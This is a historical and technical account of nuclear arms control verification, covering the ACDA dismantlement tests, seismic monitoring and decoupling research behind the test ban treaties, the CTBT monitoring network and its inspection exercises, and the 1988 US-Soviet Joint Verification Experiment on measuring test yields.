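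The dates in ACDA's final report on FT-34 suggest that Cloud Gap was reorganised. The name went out of use on 13 September 1967, five weeks before the end of the field work. The same people carried on as the Field Operations division of ACDA's Weapons Evaluation and Control Bureau, finished the test and published the results sixteen months later. Some accounts say that officials abandoned Cloud Gap after a helicopter crash killed several people during a mock inspection, but the report mentions no crash. A crash may have contributed to the decision, but it did not stop FT-34, the programme's largest experiment, which FAS describes as the project's culmination.

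By then American policy had moved away from the kind of inspection that Cloud Gap was meant to test. ACDA's *The United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* (2025), an official history from around the end of the Johnson administration that is now online, describes the change. The programme's first test plans were based on general and complete disarmament, under which inspectors would need to go almost anywhere. By the end of 1963 it was clear that the superpowers would negotiate one limited measure at a time. In its early inspection studies, ACDA had also assumed that on-site inspectors must be able to verify compliance without satellites or other national means. This required such intrusive inspections that the agency doubted any government would accept them, and in later studies it looked for ways to keep people out. On 6 October 1967, while the last FT-34 inspectors were still at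 work, Paul Warnke, then an assistant secretary of defense, said that the United States might have to depend on unilateral means to verify limits on strategic weapons.

The conflict between convincing an inspector and protecting a design continued after the project ended. In *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo (2010) treated FT-34 as the first exercise in their history of the subject and found the same problem in later exercises. According to FAS's *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads*, US officials had concluded from the tests of the 1960s that making dismantlement both secure and verifiable was a difficult and possibly insurmountable problem, and researchers were still proposing new measurement methods to get around it decades later.

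## Detecting underground nuclear tests, from 1958 to the Comprehensive Test Ban

Seismologists can record an underground nuclear explosion from another continent, so verifying a test ban does not require inspectors inside weapons plants. In the late 1950s, governments that wanted a ban depended on a prediction of how strongly an underground explosion would shake the ground, and they had data from almost no such explosions to check it against.

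### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

An underground explosion sends out several kinds of seismic waves. P waves squeeze and stretch the rock, as sound does to air, and reach a seismic station first. S waves shake the rock from side to side and travel more slowly. Rayleigh and Love waves travel along the surface. Analysts compare arrival times at several stations to work out where the shock began and how deep it was.

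Analysts can rule out most earthquakes as possible tests by their location and depth. Sykes and Evernden (1982), in *The Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban*, put more than 90 per cent of them under the oceans or at least 30 km down, far deeper than anyone can drill. For the rest, analysts study the signal. An explosion pushes outward equally in all directions, so it makes mainly P waves, and the ground at every station first moves up. In an earthquake, two blocks of crust slide past each other, which makes mainly S waves, and the ground first moves up at some stations and down at others.

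Analysts also compare two magnitudes, one measured from P waves with a period of about one second and the other from surface waves with a period of about 20 seconds. A shallow earthquake produces surface waves several times larger than those from an explosion that releases the same energy. Both magnitude scales are logarithmic, so a wave with one tenth the amplitude has a magnitude one unit lower.

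It takes a stronger signal to identify a shock than to detect it. Lay, in *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*, described the US monitoring system of the period to the National Security Council. It could detect underground explosions of 10 kilotons or more with 90 to 100 per cent certainty, but could not identify them as nuclear. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT.)

### A control system designed from one explosion

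In the spring of 1958 President Eisenhower proposed that Western and Soviet scientists meet to assess whether a test ban could be verified. The Conference of Experts met in Geneva that summer, with delegations from four Western and four Eastern countries. According to the National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans*, the conference was a technical study and not a negotiation. The experts designed a worldwide system of 160 to 170 manned posts on land and ten ships. They concluded that, with on-site inspection, the system could detect and identify explosions as small as 1 to 5 kilotons.

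The experts knew a great deal about earthquakes and had some experience with chemical explosions, but their evidence on contained underground nuclear explosions came chiefly from one shot, Rainier, which the United States fired in a Nevada tunnel on 19 September 1957. It had a yield of 1.7 kilotons, and seismologists gave it a magnitude of 4.6. The experts had to extrapolate from it to say what a 5-kiloton explosion would look like, perhaps in a different rock.

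A modest error in the extrapolation mattered because the number of earthquakes rises roughly tenfold for each one-unit drop in magnitude. If an explosion makes a wave half as high as expected, its magnitude is lower by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3, and about twice as many earthquakes are at least that large. Analysts then have to distinguish explosions of that yield from twice as many earthquakes, and inspectors may have twice as many suspicious sites to visit.

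More data came within weeks, when the United States held Hardtack II, its last test series before a moratorium, in October 1958. *Operation HARDTACK II Nuclear Events, 1958* lists tunnel shots including Logan at 5 kilotons, Evans at 0.055 and Blanca at 22. Blanca took place on 30 October, the day before formal test ban negotiations opened in Geneva. American seismologists analysed the recordings and found that the smallest explosion the Geneva system could identify was about twice as large as originally estimated, or about 10 kilotons if the original estimate was 5.

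An error of a factor of two is understandable in an estimate based on a single data point, but the timing of the correction was harmful. Both sides had endorsed the figure in August 1958, and in January 1959 the United States announced that it was wrong, based on recordings of American explosions. If the experts had met a few months later, both delegations could have examined the Logan and Blanca records together before committing themselves. Delay would also have been risky, because Eisenhower called for negotiations and announced the moratorium on the basis of the conference's optimistic report.

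### Muffling an explosion in a cavity

The US delegation soon reported a more serious problem. Normally the rock around an underground explosion vaporises, breaks or deforms permanently. But if the device hangs in a cavity so large that the walls only flex and spring back, most of the energy heats the gas inside and much less reaches the rock. Seismologists call this decoupling and measure it with the decoupling factor, which is the amplitude of the seismic waves from a tightly packed explosion divided by the amplitude from one of the same yield in a cavity.

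The physicist Albert Latter calculated that the pressure in the cavity must rise by less than half the pressure of the overlying rock. The volume needed is therefore proportional to the yield divided by the depth, and the radius grows with the cube root of that ratio. According to *False and Misleading Claims about Verification during the Senate Debate* (Sykes, 2000), a 5-kiloton explosion in salt at a depth of 820 metres would need a spherical cavity with a radius of at least 43 metres, big enough to hold the Statue of Liberty and its pedestal.

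Latter and Edward Teller claimed that a 300-kiloton explosion in a cavity could look like a one-kiloton explosion. By the same scaling, this would need a spherical cavity about 340 metres across at that depth, with a volume of about 20 million cubic metres. They also told Congress in 1960 that heat-absorbing material such as carbon could raise the reduction factor to 2,000.

American scientists tested the basic idea almost at once. In Project Cowboy, over the winter of 1959–60, they fired chemical charges of up to about a ton in a Louisiana salt mine, some packed tightly into the salt and others hung in cavities. The cavities reduced the signal by a factor of roughly 100, which showed that the effect was real, although at a scale thousands of times smaller than the explosions in dispute.

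In October 1964 the United States exploded Salmon, a 5.3-kiloton nuclear device, in a salt dome in Mississippi. The explosion left a standing cavity, in which the United States fired the 0.38-kiloton Sterling shot in December 1966.

| Evidence | Decoupling factor | Drop in magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation by Latter and Teller | 300 | 2.5 |
| Their calculation with carbon in the cavity | 2,000 | 3.3 |
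| Cowboy, chemical charges in salt | about 100 | 2.0 |
| Sterling, low-frequency waves | about 70 | 1.8 |
| Sterling, high-frequency waves | less than 20 | less than 1.3 |

The measurements showed that decoupling works, but Sterling's factor was less than a quarter of the early estimate. Very small nuclear explosions in Nevada showed that carbon did not provide the extra reduction. Because the factor was lower at high frequencies, stations close enough to record those waves could recover some of the lost signal.

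It remained unclear whether anyone could use decoupling in secret. Salmon, the explosion that made the cavity for Sterling, was fourteen times as powerful as Sterling itself, so a government that wanted to cheat would have to dig its cavity instead. Sykes knew of no nuclear explosion by any country in a cavity mined for decoupling in salt or hard rock. The nearest Soviet equivalent was an explosion of 8 to 10 kilotons in 1976, in a salt cavity created by a 64-kiloton shot. The cavity was too small to muffle it fully, and many seismic stations recorded the explosion at magnitude 4.06.

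Sykes, who had worked on test ban verification for over thirty years and favoured the treaty, thought practical obstacles ruled out hiding tests above a few kilotons in underground cavities. Dissolving a cavity out of salt takes about seven times its volume in water, and the surrounding salt slowly deforms. Fifteen Soviet cavities at a depth of 1,100 metres collapsed because operators did not fill them quickly enough. In hard rock, radioactive gas can escape through cracks. When the United States set off a kiloton of chemical explosive underground in Nevada in 1993, tracer gases kept reaching the surface along faults for months. However, Larry Turnbull, chief scientist of the US intelligence community's arms control staff, held that builders could make large cavities in salt or hard rock, and that these would cost little compared with the nuclear material.

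Sterling could not settle this dispute because it measured how well decoupling works once a cavity exists. The relevant field test would be a red team exercise in which engineers secretly dig a huge cavity, dispose of the excavated material and contain an explosion while their own country's intelligence services look for them. That would be extremely expensive, and using a nuclear device would now break the norm against testing that the exercise was meant to protect. Analysts have therefore had to combine a measured decoupling factor with judgements about mining, containment and espionage.

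### What the negotiators did with the data

In Geneva, the Soviet delegation dismissed the Hardtack figures and the cavity theory as attempts to prevent an agreement. American opponents of a ban, in Congress and the executive branch, called them conclusive proof that a complete ban could not be verified. The Hardtack data supported neither conclusion. They were real measurements, and negotiators could respond to a higher identification limit by discussing more inspections or better instruments. The cavity theory was a stronger argument against a complete ban, but nobody had yet tested it with a nuclear explosion.

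Early in 1960 the Eisenhower administration changed its proposal, offering a treaty that would ban underground tests only above seismic magnitude 4.75, with an estimated 20 on-site inspections a year. Because the limit was a magnitude and not a yield, the negotiators did not have to agree on how strongly each kind of rock or cavity transmits an explosion. The United States also proposed joint seismic research with the Soviet Union to lower the limit over time. Soviet negotiators accepted the general approach, with a moratorium on smaller tests. But relations collapsed in May 1960 after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the scientists planning the research went home without filing a report.

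The United States had meanwhile begun its own research programme, Project Vela, to improve seismic monitoring and other ways of detecting tests. It paid for a worldwide network of standard seismographs and for experiments such as Salmon and Sterling. Some of the new data made it look harder to tell explosions from earthquakes. Seismologists had assumed that explosions could not generate Love waves, but many underground shots in Nevada did, particularly those in hard rock. Sykes and Evernden wrote that the failure of this assumption left seismologists unable to guarantee identification in 1963 and did much to thwart President Kennedy's attempt at a complete ban. Researchers later explained that an explosion releases stress already in the rock, and that this release acts like a small earthquake and generates the waves.

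Sykes and Evernden thought that the world might well have had a complete ban in 1963 if seismologists had done the necessary research by then. The record of the negotiations makes this doubtful. Kennedy lowered his demand to seven inspections a year on Soviet territory. Khrushchev offered two or three, then withdrew the offer, saying that the West would use inspections for espionage. The United States also asked for eight to ten automatic seismic stations, and the Soviet Union offered three. Better seismology would have left fewer shocks unidentified and so weakened the case for a high inspection quota, but it would not have removed Soviet fears of spying or the opposition of the US weapons laboratories.

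The Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 avoided the problem of detecting underground tests by leaving them legal. It banned explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which both sides thought they could detect with their own sensors. It contained no special verification provisions.

Desk analysis also had successes in the following years. In 1972 the United States gave the UN disarmament committee a list of 25 "anomalous" earthquakes that supposedly resembled explosions. Sykes and two colleagues reanalysed them in 1976, without any new explosions or instruments, and found that about half looked like ordinary earthquakes. Most of the original magnitudes had come from only one or two stations, and much of the existing data had gone unused.

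### Three rehearsals before and during the treaty talks

The Group of Scientific Experts, which some researchers now propose as a model for AI verification, began meeting in Geneva in 1976 under the UN-linked disarmament conference. Its job was to develop and test a worldwide exchange of seismic data for a future test ban. *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, a history of Norway's seismic institute by its scientists Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, dates the group's three global technical tests, GSETT-1, 2 and 3, to 1984, 1991 and 1995–2000. Determining the yield of declared tests was a separate problem, which a joint US-Soviet experiment addressed in 1988.

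| Test | Stations taking part | Main faults |
|---|---|---|
| GSETT-1, October to December 1984 | About 75, in 37 countries | Stations sent mostly measurements read off their records. Messages over the weather services' telegraph network went missing or arrived late, and analysts could not match many signals to an event. |
| GSETT-2, April to June 1991 | About 60, in 34 countries | Four data centres processed the same records and had trouble reconciling their results. Analysts had too much work, and the southern hemisphere had few stations. |
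| GSETT-3, from January 1995 | More than 40 primary stations by 1996, with auxiliary stations on call | Coverage was still uneven, and the estimated locations of many events were not accurate enough. |

These field trials tested the organisation as much as the instruments. The seismometers worked in 1984, but the telegraph links caused problems, as did the decision to send numbers instead of full recordings. The group therefore exchanged full recordings in the second test, and it replaced the four centres with one for the third. A calculation of network sensitivity would hardly have shown that four competent centres would produce event lists that were hard to reconcile.

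The rehearsals also came early enough to affect the treaty. Negotiators worked on the text from 1994 to 1996 and, according to Ringdal and his co-authors, drew heavily on the group's results. They adopted the two-tier design of GSETT-3, with 50 primary stations that send data continuously and 120 auxiliary stations that supply recordings on request. If the group had waited for a mandate to test a signed treaty's monitoring system, the negotiators would have had to choose a design without trying it first, as the experts did in 1958.

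Location errors took longer to fix. The treaty limits an inspection area to 1,000 square kilometres, the area of a circle with a radius of about 18 km. In 1982 Sykes and Evernden considered an error of 10 to 25 km normal with good data, so inspectors could have searched the wrong area. From 1999 specialists from about twenty countries met annually in Oslo to correct the travel times of seismic waves through different regions, using events whose true positions they knew. Ringdal and colleagues call the results essential to the successful calibration of the seismic network.

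### A treaty without a finished network

The UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3. It opened for signature two weeks later, and 71 states signed on the first day. The treaty provides for an International Monitoring System of 321 stations and 16 laboratories. Besides seismic stations, the system includes underwater microphones, infrasound stations that detect very low-frequency sound from explosions in the air, and radionuclide stations that collect radioactive particles and gases. No facility was certified until 2000, when the large Norwegian seismic array passed.

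The signatories were not fully relying on an untested network, however. The treaty enters into force only after 44 named states have ratified it, and the monitoring system must be operational by then, so governments could commit themselves politically in 1996 and put off full legal reliance until the network existed. The drawback is that any of the 44 states can hold up the treaty indefinitely.

In the meantime, people could still misread a working network. On 16 August 1997 a small seismic event occurred near the Russian test site on Novaya Zemlya, where US agencies had observed activity two days earlier. The US government first located the event using only two stations, and the CIA issued an alert that Russia had probably conducted a nuclear test. According to Sykes, the prototype data centre had placed the event well offshore within hours, and seismologists in four countries soon identified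 it as an earthquake. The State Department had already complained to the Russian ambassador. Officials acted without better data that were already available, so better sensors would not have prevented the false alarm.

Verification was again a prominent issue in October 1999, when the US Senate rejected the treaty. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2008), supporters said that any test small enough to escape detection would not affect the strategic balance, while opponents saw many opportunities for evasion and a serious disadvantage for the United States. Senator Trent Lott, the majority leader, cited Turnbull's view that decoupling could make a 70-kiloton test look like a one-kiloton test.

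Lott's factor of 70 matches the low-frequency measurement from Sterling, a shot of 0.38 kilotons. Applying it to 70 kilotons means extrapolating by a factor of more than 180, and the scaling rule above implies a cavity over 200 metres across. Two American scientific societies had said a few days earlier that decoupling was credible only for countries with extensive testing experience, and only up to a few kilotons. According to Sykes, nobody challenged the larger claims during the debate. In *Summing Up*, Hafemeister had argued from his experience with earlier treaties that technical issues become much less politicised at the end if they are presented early. In 1999 the Senate voted less than two weeks after the vote was scheduled, and only one witness testified specifically on verification, in a closed session.

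### What North Korea's tests showed

North Korea carried out six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, and the international monitoring network detected all of them. The first was probably below a kiloton and took place when the network was far from complete. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), whose preparatory commission runs the network, treats this record as proof that the network is effective (CTBTO, 2026).

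The detection of all six North Korean tests is good evidence that the network can detect undisguised explosions of that size at a known site. The sample is statistically weak, because six detections without a miss still leave an upper bound of about 39 per cent on the miss rate. Most of the confidence in the network therefore comes from its daily record of detecting earthquakes and from measured noise levels at its stations. North Korea also announced its tests, so they don't show how well the network would detect a test that a state tried to hide.

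Ringdal and his co-authors say that the system also detected the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998. Their claim is too broad, because seismologists abroad found no sign in their recordings of the two explosions of less than a kiloton that India announced on 13 May that year.

Seismic waves can show that an explosion happened, but radioactive gas is better evidence that it was nuclear, and the gas may stay underground. A station in Canada detected xenon after North Korea's 2006 test. No station in the monitoring network detected any after the 2009 test, and after the 2013 test, detection took more than seven weeks. The delay hardly matters when a state announces its test, but if a state denied testing, inspectors would have to visit the site.

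### The network today

CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes the status of the monitoring stations at the end of 2025. Each station must meet technical specifications and performance criteria to be certified, so certification is a small field test of that station.

| Type of station | Planned | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 50 | 45 |
| Auxiliary seismic | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | 11 |
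| Infrasound | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide | 80 | 73 |
| Total | 321 | 293 |

Fourteen of the sixteen laboratories are also certified, which brings the share of the whole system that is certified to 91 per cent. Work has not started on 13 stations. The radionuclide stations are to include 40 systems for detecting noble gases such as xenon, and 26 of these have passed certification.

Keeping the old stations working may now be harder than finishing the new ones. More than 130 stations needed maintenance or technical support in 2025. The CTBTO has extended the life of major equipment to postpone replacing it, and says it cannot keep running the equipment beyond that extended life. But member states have frozen its budget in nominal terms for 2026 and 2027. Engineers also have to review a station's certification after a significant change of equipment, so testing continues after a station is first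 certified.

Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, told Chernenko in *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* that the designers of its monitoring network aimed to detect explosions equivalent to 1,000 tonnes of TNT anywhere in the world, and that the network can now detect explosions of 500 tonnes. These figures do not apply to muffled explosions. The treaty bans explosions of any size, and Floyd accepted that the network will never detect those with yields close to zero. For these he pointed to consultation, confidence-building measures and, as a last resort, on-site inspection.

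### Practising inspections that nobody can yet request

On-site inspections cannot take place until the treaty enters into force, so the CTBTO rehearses them. It held its first full-scale exercise in 2008 on the former Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, and a second in Jordan in 2014. The equipment grew from about 50 tonnes to 150, and in Jordan the inspectors used 15 of the 17 techniques that the treaty allows. They did not practise drilling for radioactive samples, which may be the only way to get conclusive evidence from a well-contained explosion.

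Another twelve years passed before the third exercise. In 2024 the CTBTO tested new equipment and procedures in Hungary, with 40 stand-in inspectors and an inspection area of 382 square kilometres (CTBTO, 2024). The full exercise began in Namibia on 10 October 2026 and was due to run until 20 November. *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (Xinhua, 2026) reports about 250 experts, including external evaluators. *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* (Hartman, 2026) puts the cost at 150 million Namibian dollars and the search area at about 900 square kilometres, close to the treaty's maximum.

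A separate team wrote the scenario and placed the evidence. Some participants play the inspected state and others the states that asked for the inspection. The exercise tests searching, logistics and negotiation under fairly realistic conditions, but there is no nuclear material on the site, so the final step of finding traces of a real explosion depends on surrogates. Floyd told Chernenko that realism is useful because nobody can foresee everything when planning only on paper. He runs the organisation that holds the exercises, but the 1984 and 1991 seismic tests support his view, because the telegraph failures and mismatched event lists were the sort of faults that planners miss.

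It is harder to find a government whose decision on the treaty has depended on these exercises. By August 2026, 179 states had ratified it, according to *UN chief says nuclear tests 'shatter trust,' wants global test ban* (Gungor, 2026), but nine of the 44 required ratifications were missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, citing parity with the United States. Within weeks it had finished the last of its 32 monitoring facilities, and its experts are taking part in the exercise in Namibia.

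## The 1988 joint experiment on measuring nuclear test yields

On 3 July 1974 President Nixon and General Secretary Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limits underground nuclear weapon tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Seismic stations around the world detect explosions of that size, but it is difficult to measure their yield accurately enough to tell a lawful test of 150 kilotons from an unlawful one of 200 or 300.

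Verification had little influence on the choice of yield limit. Van der Vink and Paine (1993) report in *The Politics of Verification* that the head of ACDA recommended 75 kilotons and that Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Secretary of State Kissinger raised the figure to 150 after hearing overnight that the defense secretary insisted on it. Distant seismic stations could have monitored any of the three limits. The negotiators also knew that weapon designers cannot predict a yield exactly. Ifft, who was deputy head of the US delegation, writes in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that the two sides agreed not to count one or two slight, unintended breaches a year as violations.

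The treaty required the two countries, once they had ratified it, to exchange data on the rock at their test sites and the yields of two past tests in each geologically distinct area. Seismologists needed these data to improve their yield estimates, but the US Senate did not consent to ratification until 1990. Both countries said from 1976 that they were observing the treaty's limit, but they did not exchange the data until June 1988.

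### From a seismic wave to a yield

To estimate a yield, an analyst measures the largest swing *A* in the first few seconds of the P wave, and the period *T* of that swing. The magnitude is

*m* = log(*A*/*T*) + *C*

where *C* corrects for the distance to the station. The analyst averages *m* over many stations and then works out the yield *q* from a second formula:

*m* = *a* + *b* log *q* + bias correction

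The constants *a* and *b* come from past explosions of known yield. The American values are secret, but they are based on US tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. Because magnitude depends on the logarithm of the yield, a small error in magnitude produces a large error in the estimated yield. With an illustrative value of 0.8 for *b*, an error of 0.1 in *m* would change the estimated yield by a third.

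The bias correction accounts for differences between test sites. The upper mantle under Nevada is hot and absorbs much of the signal, while the colder rock under the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lets more of it through. Without the correction, the Nevada formula would overestimate the yield of every Soviet test there. American scientists had known since the 1960s how large the effect could be. In 1965 the United States exploded Longshot, an 80-kiloton device, on an Alaskan island, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

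The US government told policymakers that its seismic estimates were uncertain by a factor of two at the 95 per cent confidence level. For a 150-kiloton test, 95 estimates in 100 should therefore fall between 75 and 300 kilotons, most of them much closer to 150. The figures below assume that errors in magnitude are normally distributed and that the average estimate is correct.

| Uncertainty factor | 95% of readings of a 150-kiloton test | Middle half of the readings | Chance that a 200-kiloton test reads 150 or less | Chance that a 300-kiloton test reads 150 or less |
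|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75–300 kt | 118–190 kt | 21% | 2.5% |
| 1.5 | 100–225 kt | 130–172 kt | 8% | less than 0.1% |
| 1.3 | 115–195 kt | 137–164 kt | 1.6% | practically zero |

A government that violates the 150-kiloton limit cannot control whether measurement error makes its tests look larger or smaller. Lamb (1988), in *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods*, calculates that even with an uncertainty factor of two, there is one chance in 1,600 that two 300-kiloton tests would both appear to be within the limit. But this applies only to random errors, which vary from test to test. If the bias correction is wrong, every estimate for that site is wrong in the same direction, and further tests do not reveal the mistake. The uncertainty also produces false alarms, since half the readings will exceed the limit if a country always tests at exactly 150 kilotons.

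Seismologists can reduce the random error by combining P waves with Rayleigh waves and with Lg waves, which travel through the earth's crust. If *Z* methods have independent errors and the same uncertainty factor *K*, the combined factor is *K*^(1/√*Z*). With a factor of 2 for each method, two methods give a combined factor of about 1.6 and three give 1.5. To reduce the systematic error, seismologists need to calibrate the test site using explosions of known yield at that site. Lamb summarised recent studies and put the uncertainty factor of the best seismic methods at 1.5 to 1.6 when the stations are outside the Soviet Union and the site is uncalibrated, and at 1.3 after calibration.

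### From a crushed cable to a yield

The other method uses the shock wave close to the explosion, where the pressure is so high that rock flows like a fluid. A stronger explosion drives the shock wave outward faster. The American version is CORRTEX (Continuous Reflectometry for Radius versus Time Experiments).

Crews first drill a satellite hole about 10 metres from the hole that holds the nuclear device, and slightly deeper. For a test near the limit, the device sits about 650 metres down. They lower a coaxial cable into the satellite hole and connect it to a recorder, which *Test ban compliance* (1987), an article in *Science*, describes as the size of a suitcase. The recorder sends electrical pulses down the cable at intervals of 10 to 90 millionths of a second. After the explosion the shock wave crushes the cable at the nearest point and then further and further up. Each pulse bounces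 back from the crushed point, so its travel time gives the length *L* of intact cable. If *d* is the sideways distance to the device and *L*₀ the length at the first crushing, the radius of the shock wave is

*R* = √(*d*² + (*L*₀ − *L*)²)

The analyst then looks for the yield *W* that best fits a formula from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory:

*R* = 6.29 *W*^(1/3) (*t*/*W*^(1/3))^0.475

Here *R* is in metres, *W* in kilotons and the time *t* in milliseconds. For a 150-kiloton explosion, the analyst uses readings from about 0.5 to 2.7 milliseconds after detonation, as the radius grows from 11 to 24 metres. At 1.5 milliseconds the formula gives a radius of 18.3 metres.

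The method's weakness is that small errors in the measured radius cause large errors in the estimated yield. Collecting the powers of *W* shows that the radius at any given moment varies only as *W*^0.175, so the estimated yield varies as roughly the 5.7th power of the measured radius. If a surveying mistake makes the radius look one metre too large, an error of 5 per cent, the estimate rises from 150 to about 203 kilotons. Lamb likewise gives an error of about 50 kilotons per metre.

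CORRTEX's accuracy also depends on the geology and layout of the test. The formula works at American test sites because the radius in the rocks there hardly depends on rock type during this short interval. Lamb wrote that nobody understood well why this was so, and that some other rocks behave very differently. Even in Nevada, the formula gave only about 60 per cent of the true yield for one small explosion in loose sediment. A long canister around the device can also distort the shock wave. Van der Vink and Paine cite calculations that placing the device at one end of its canister could change the apparent yield by a factor of three or four. The host therefore has to accept restrictions on how it sets up its test and let foreigners check that it follows them.

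The State Department said that CORRTEX agreed to within 15 per cent with yields from radiochemical analysis of the debris for tests above 50 kilotons in familiar Nevada rock. It expected an uncertainty factor of 1.3 at the Soviet site. By then American crews had used CORRTEX in about 100 tests, but nearly always with the cable in the same hole as the device. They had tried it only four times in a satellite hole, the arrangement proposed for the treaty. Even if all four readings fell within the expected band, up to 53 per cent of future readings could plausibly fall outside it. That estimate uses only the number of readings, and analysts also had the sizes of the errors and data from an older cable system. Still, nobody had tried the method in Soviet rock with a Soviet device, which was a fair reason to hold a trial.

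### The accusations against the Soviet Union

As soon as the limit took effect in 1976, the US Air Force centre that monitors foreign tests began reporting Soviet yields well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the yield estimates needed a bias correction, but it recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data suggested, to make sure it did not underestimate Soviet tests.

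Suppose that Soviet geology doubles the apparent yield, so that a lawful test of 150 kilotons looks like 300 kilotons without any correction. Because magnitudes are logarithmic, half the proper correction divides the estimate by √2 instead of 2, and the test still looks like 212 kilotons. The panel's caution made analysts less likely to miss a violation, but it also made false alarms routine.

The Reagan administration told Congress repeatedly that the Soviet Union had probably violated the treaty. In May 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on technical questions, found the estimated yields consistent with compliance. British seismologists had long estimated lower yields than their American colleagues because they allowed more fully for the harder Soviet rock. Ifft says that experts eventually accepted the British figures as more accurate, but that outsiders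 do not know whether some Soviet tests exceeded the limit. Much of the correction came from reanalysing existing records, without a new trial.

President Reagan called for CORRTEX because he considered distant seismic measurements too inaccurate. His administration wanted to use it on every Soviet test above 50 kilotons. Robert Barker, who led the test negotiations for the United States, told the Senate in 1987 that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might have been as large as 300. By then, most Soviet intercontinental missile warheads had yields of around 500 kilotons, so the administration argued that an occasional test of 300 to 450 kilotons could be militarily useful.

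Van der Vink and Paine call this a misuse of the uncertainty factor, since a 300-kiloton test has only one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 kilotons or less. Barker's statement about a single reading was roughly right for an analyst who had no other idea of the yield. But it was a poor guide to what the Soviet Union could get away with, because Soviet planners would have to consider the 39-in-40 chance that such a test would measure above 150 kilotons. The Nixon and Ford administrations had accepted the same factor of two, reasoning that sustained cheating would show up and that a single excessive test would bring little advantage. As with SALT, Reagan's officials applied a stricter standard to much the same evidence.

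### Seismic stations near the test site

Barker had a stronger argument about the evidence for seismology. He told the Senate that seismologists had "no hard data" from Soviet explosions and were extrapolating from tests in distant rock. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private American environmental organisation that favoured a test ban, had already begun to collect some of the missing evidence. In May 1986 it agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismic stations around the Semipalatinsk site, and installation began that July. According to *Verifying a Nuclear Test Ban*, a 1988 talk to a scientific colloquium, this was the first time American scientists had worked on arms control verification inside the Soviet Union.

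The Soviet Union was observing a testing moratorium when the stations opened, so they had no Soviet nuclear explosions to record until testing resumed in February 1987. In September 1987 fourteen American scientists and their Soviet colleagues set off three large chemical explosions in the region. They wanted to measure the sensitivity of the three stations, test how well high-frequency waves travel there, and compare chemical explosions with nuclear ones and earthquakes, according to Cochran (1989), in a paper on the joint project. Researchers ran a similar experiment in Nevada in April 1988. They used 10 tons of TNT, according to the Black Rock Desert Wiki's *1988 Nuclear Verification Experiment*.

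A private group could gather this kind of field evidence without a nuclear device or a deep satellite hole. The evidence could show how the local rock transmits waves, and that the Soviet Union would tolerate foreign instruments near a secret site. But it could not fully calibrate the site for large tests, because a ten-ton explosion is only one fifteen-thousandth of the treaty limit. For an accurate calibration, seismologists still needed the true yields of some large Soviet explosions.

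In July 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey install twelve stations in the Soviet Union, but the White House rejected the idea. In June 1988 the administration told a House committee that Soviet-based stations to compare with CORRTEX would serve "no practical purpose". It also said there were too few data to support the accuracy claimed for seismology. The administration could reasonably have doubted that claim or refused to pay for the stations, but it was inconsistent to hold the lack of data against seismology while rejecting stations that could have provided the data.

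### Two explosions in four weeks

At their Washington summit in December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to hold a Joint Verification Experiment, with one nuclear explosion at each country's test site. Their foreign ministers signed the detailed agreement in Moscow in May 1988. In a statement on the day of the first explosion, the White House said the United States hoped to give the Soviet Union the information it needed to accept routine use of CORRTEX (Reagan Library 1988). By that account, the experiment was mainly a demonstration, because the administration had already decided that CORRTEX was the most accurate technique available.

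The United States exploded its device, called Kearsarge, in Nevada on 17 August 1988, with several dozen Soviet scientists present. The Soviet Union conducted its test near Semipalatinsk on 14 September, with Americans present. Each side measured the yield at both sites with its own hydrodynamic equipment, and the Soviet system resembled CORRTEX. Soviet seismologists also estimated the Nevada yield from distant stations.

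The published results from Nevada were awkward for the United States. According to van der Vink and Paine, the *Washington Post* reported CORRTEX readings of about 155 to 163 kilotons, over the treaty limit. The Soviet news agency TASS announced that the distant Soviet stations, which American specialists had called unreliable, had measured 140 kilotons, the planned yield. The State Department said the test had stayed within the limit. In 2005 Viktor Mikhailov, who had led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, told a Russian newspaper that the real yield had been 180 kilotons.

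These figures do not show which method was better. If both had an uncertainty factor of 1.3, any true yield between about 125 and 182 kilotons would be consistent with all the readings, and even Mikhailov's figure falls just inside that range. One explosion could have revealed a gross failure in either method, but it was not enough to compare two methods with such similar claimed accuracy. The CORRTEX readings did show that a country testing close to a treaty's limit should expect some of its tests to look like violations, whichever method the other side uses.

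The US government did not release the yield of the Soviet explosion or of five earlier Soviet tests for which Moscow had supplied data. Van der Vink and Paine say the Soviet Union had given permission to release the yields, but the former US ambassador to the talks declared in a lawsuit over the data that the two sides had never agreed on release. Five of these six calibration points came from old records and needed no new explosion. The joint experiment therefore added little to the calibration of the site, although it provided a yield that Americans had measured themselves.

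In 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of many older tests. Seismologists had Lg measurements of four of them from a station in Norway, and the yields they estimated from these were all within a factor of 1.3 of the published ones. Van der Vink and Paine take this as support for seismology. But four tests are as small a sample as the administration's four satellite-hole trials, so the result should be treated with the same caution.

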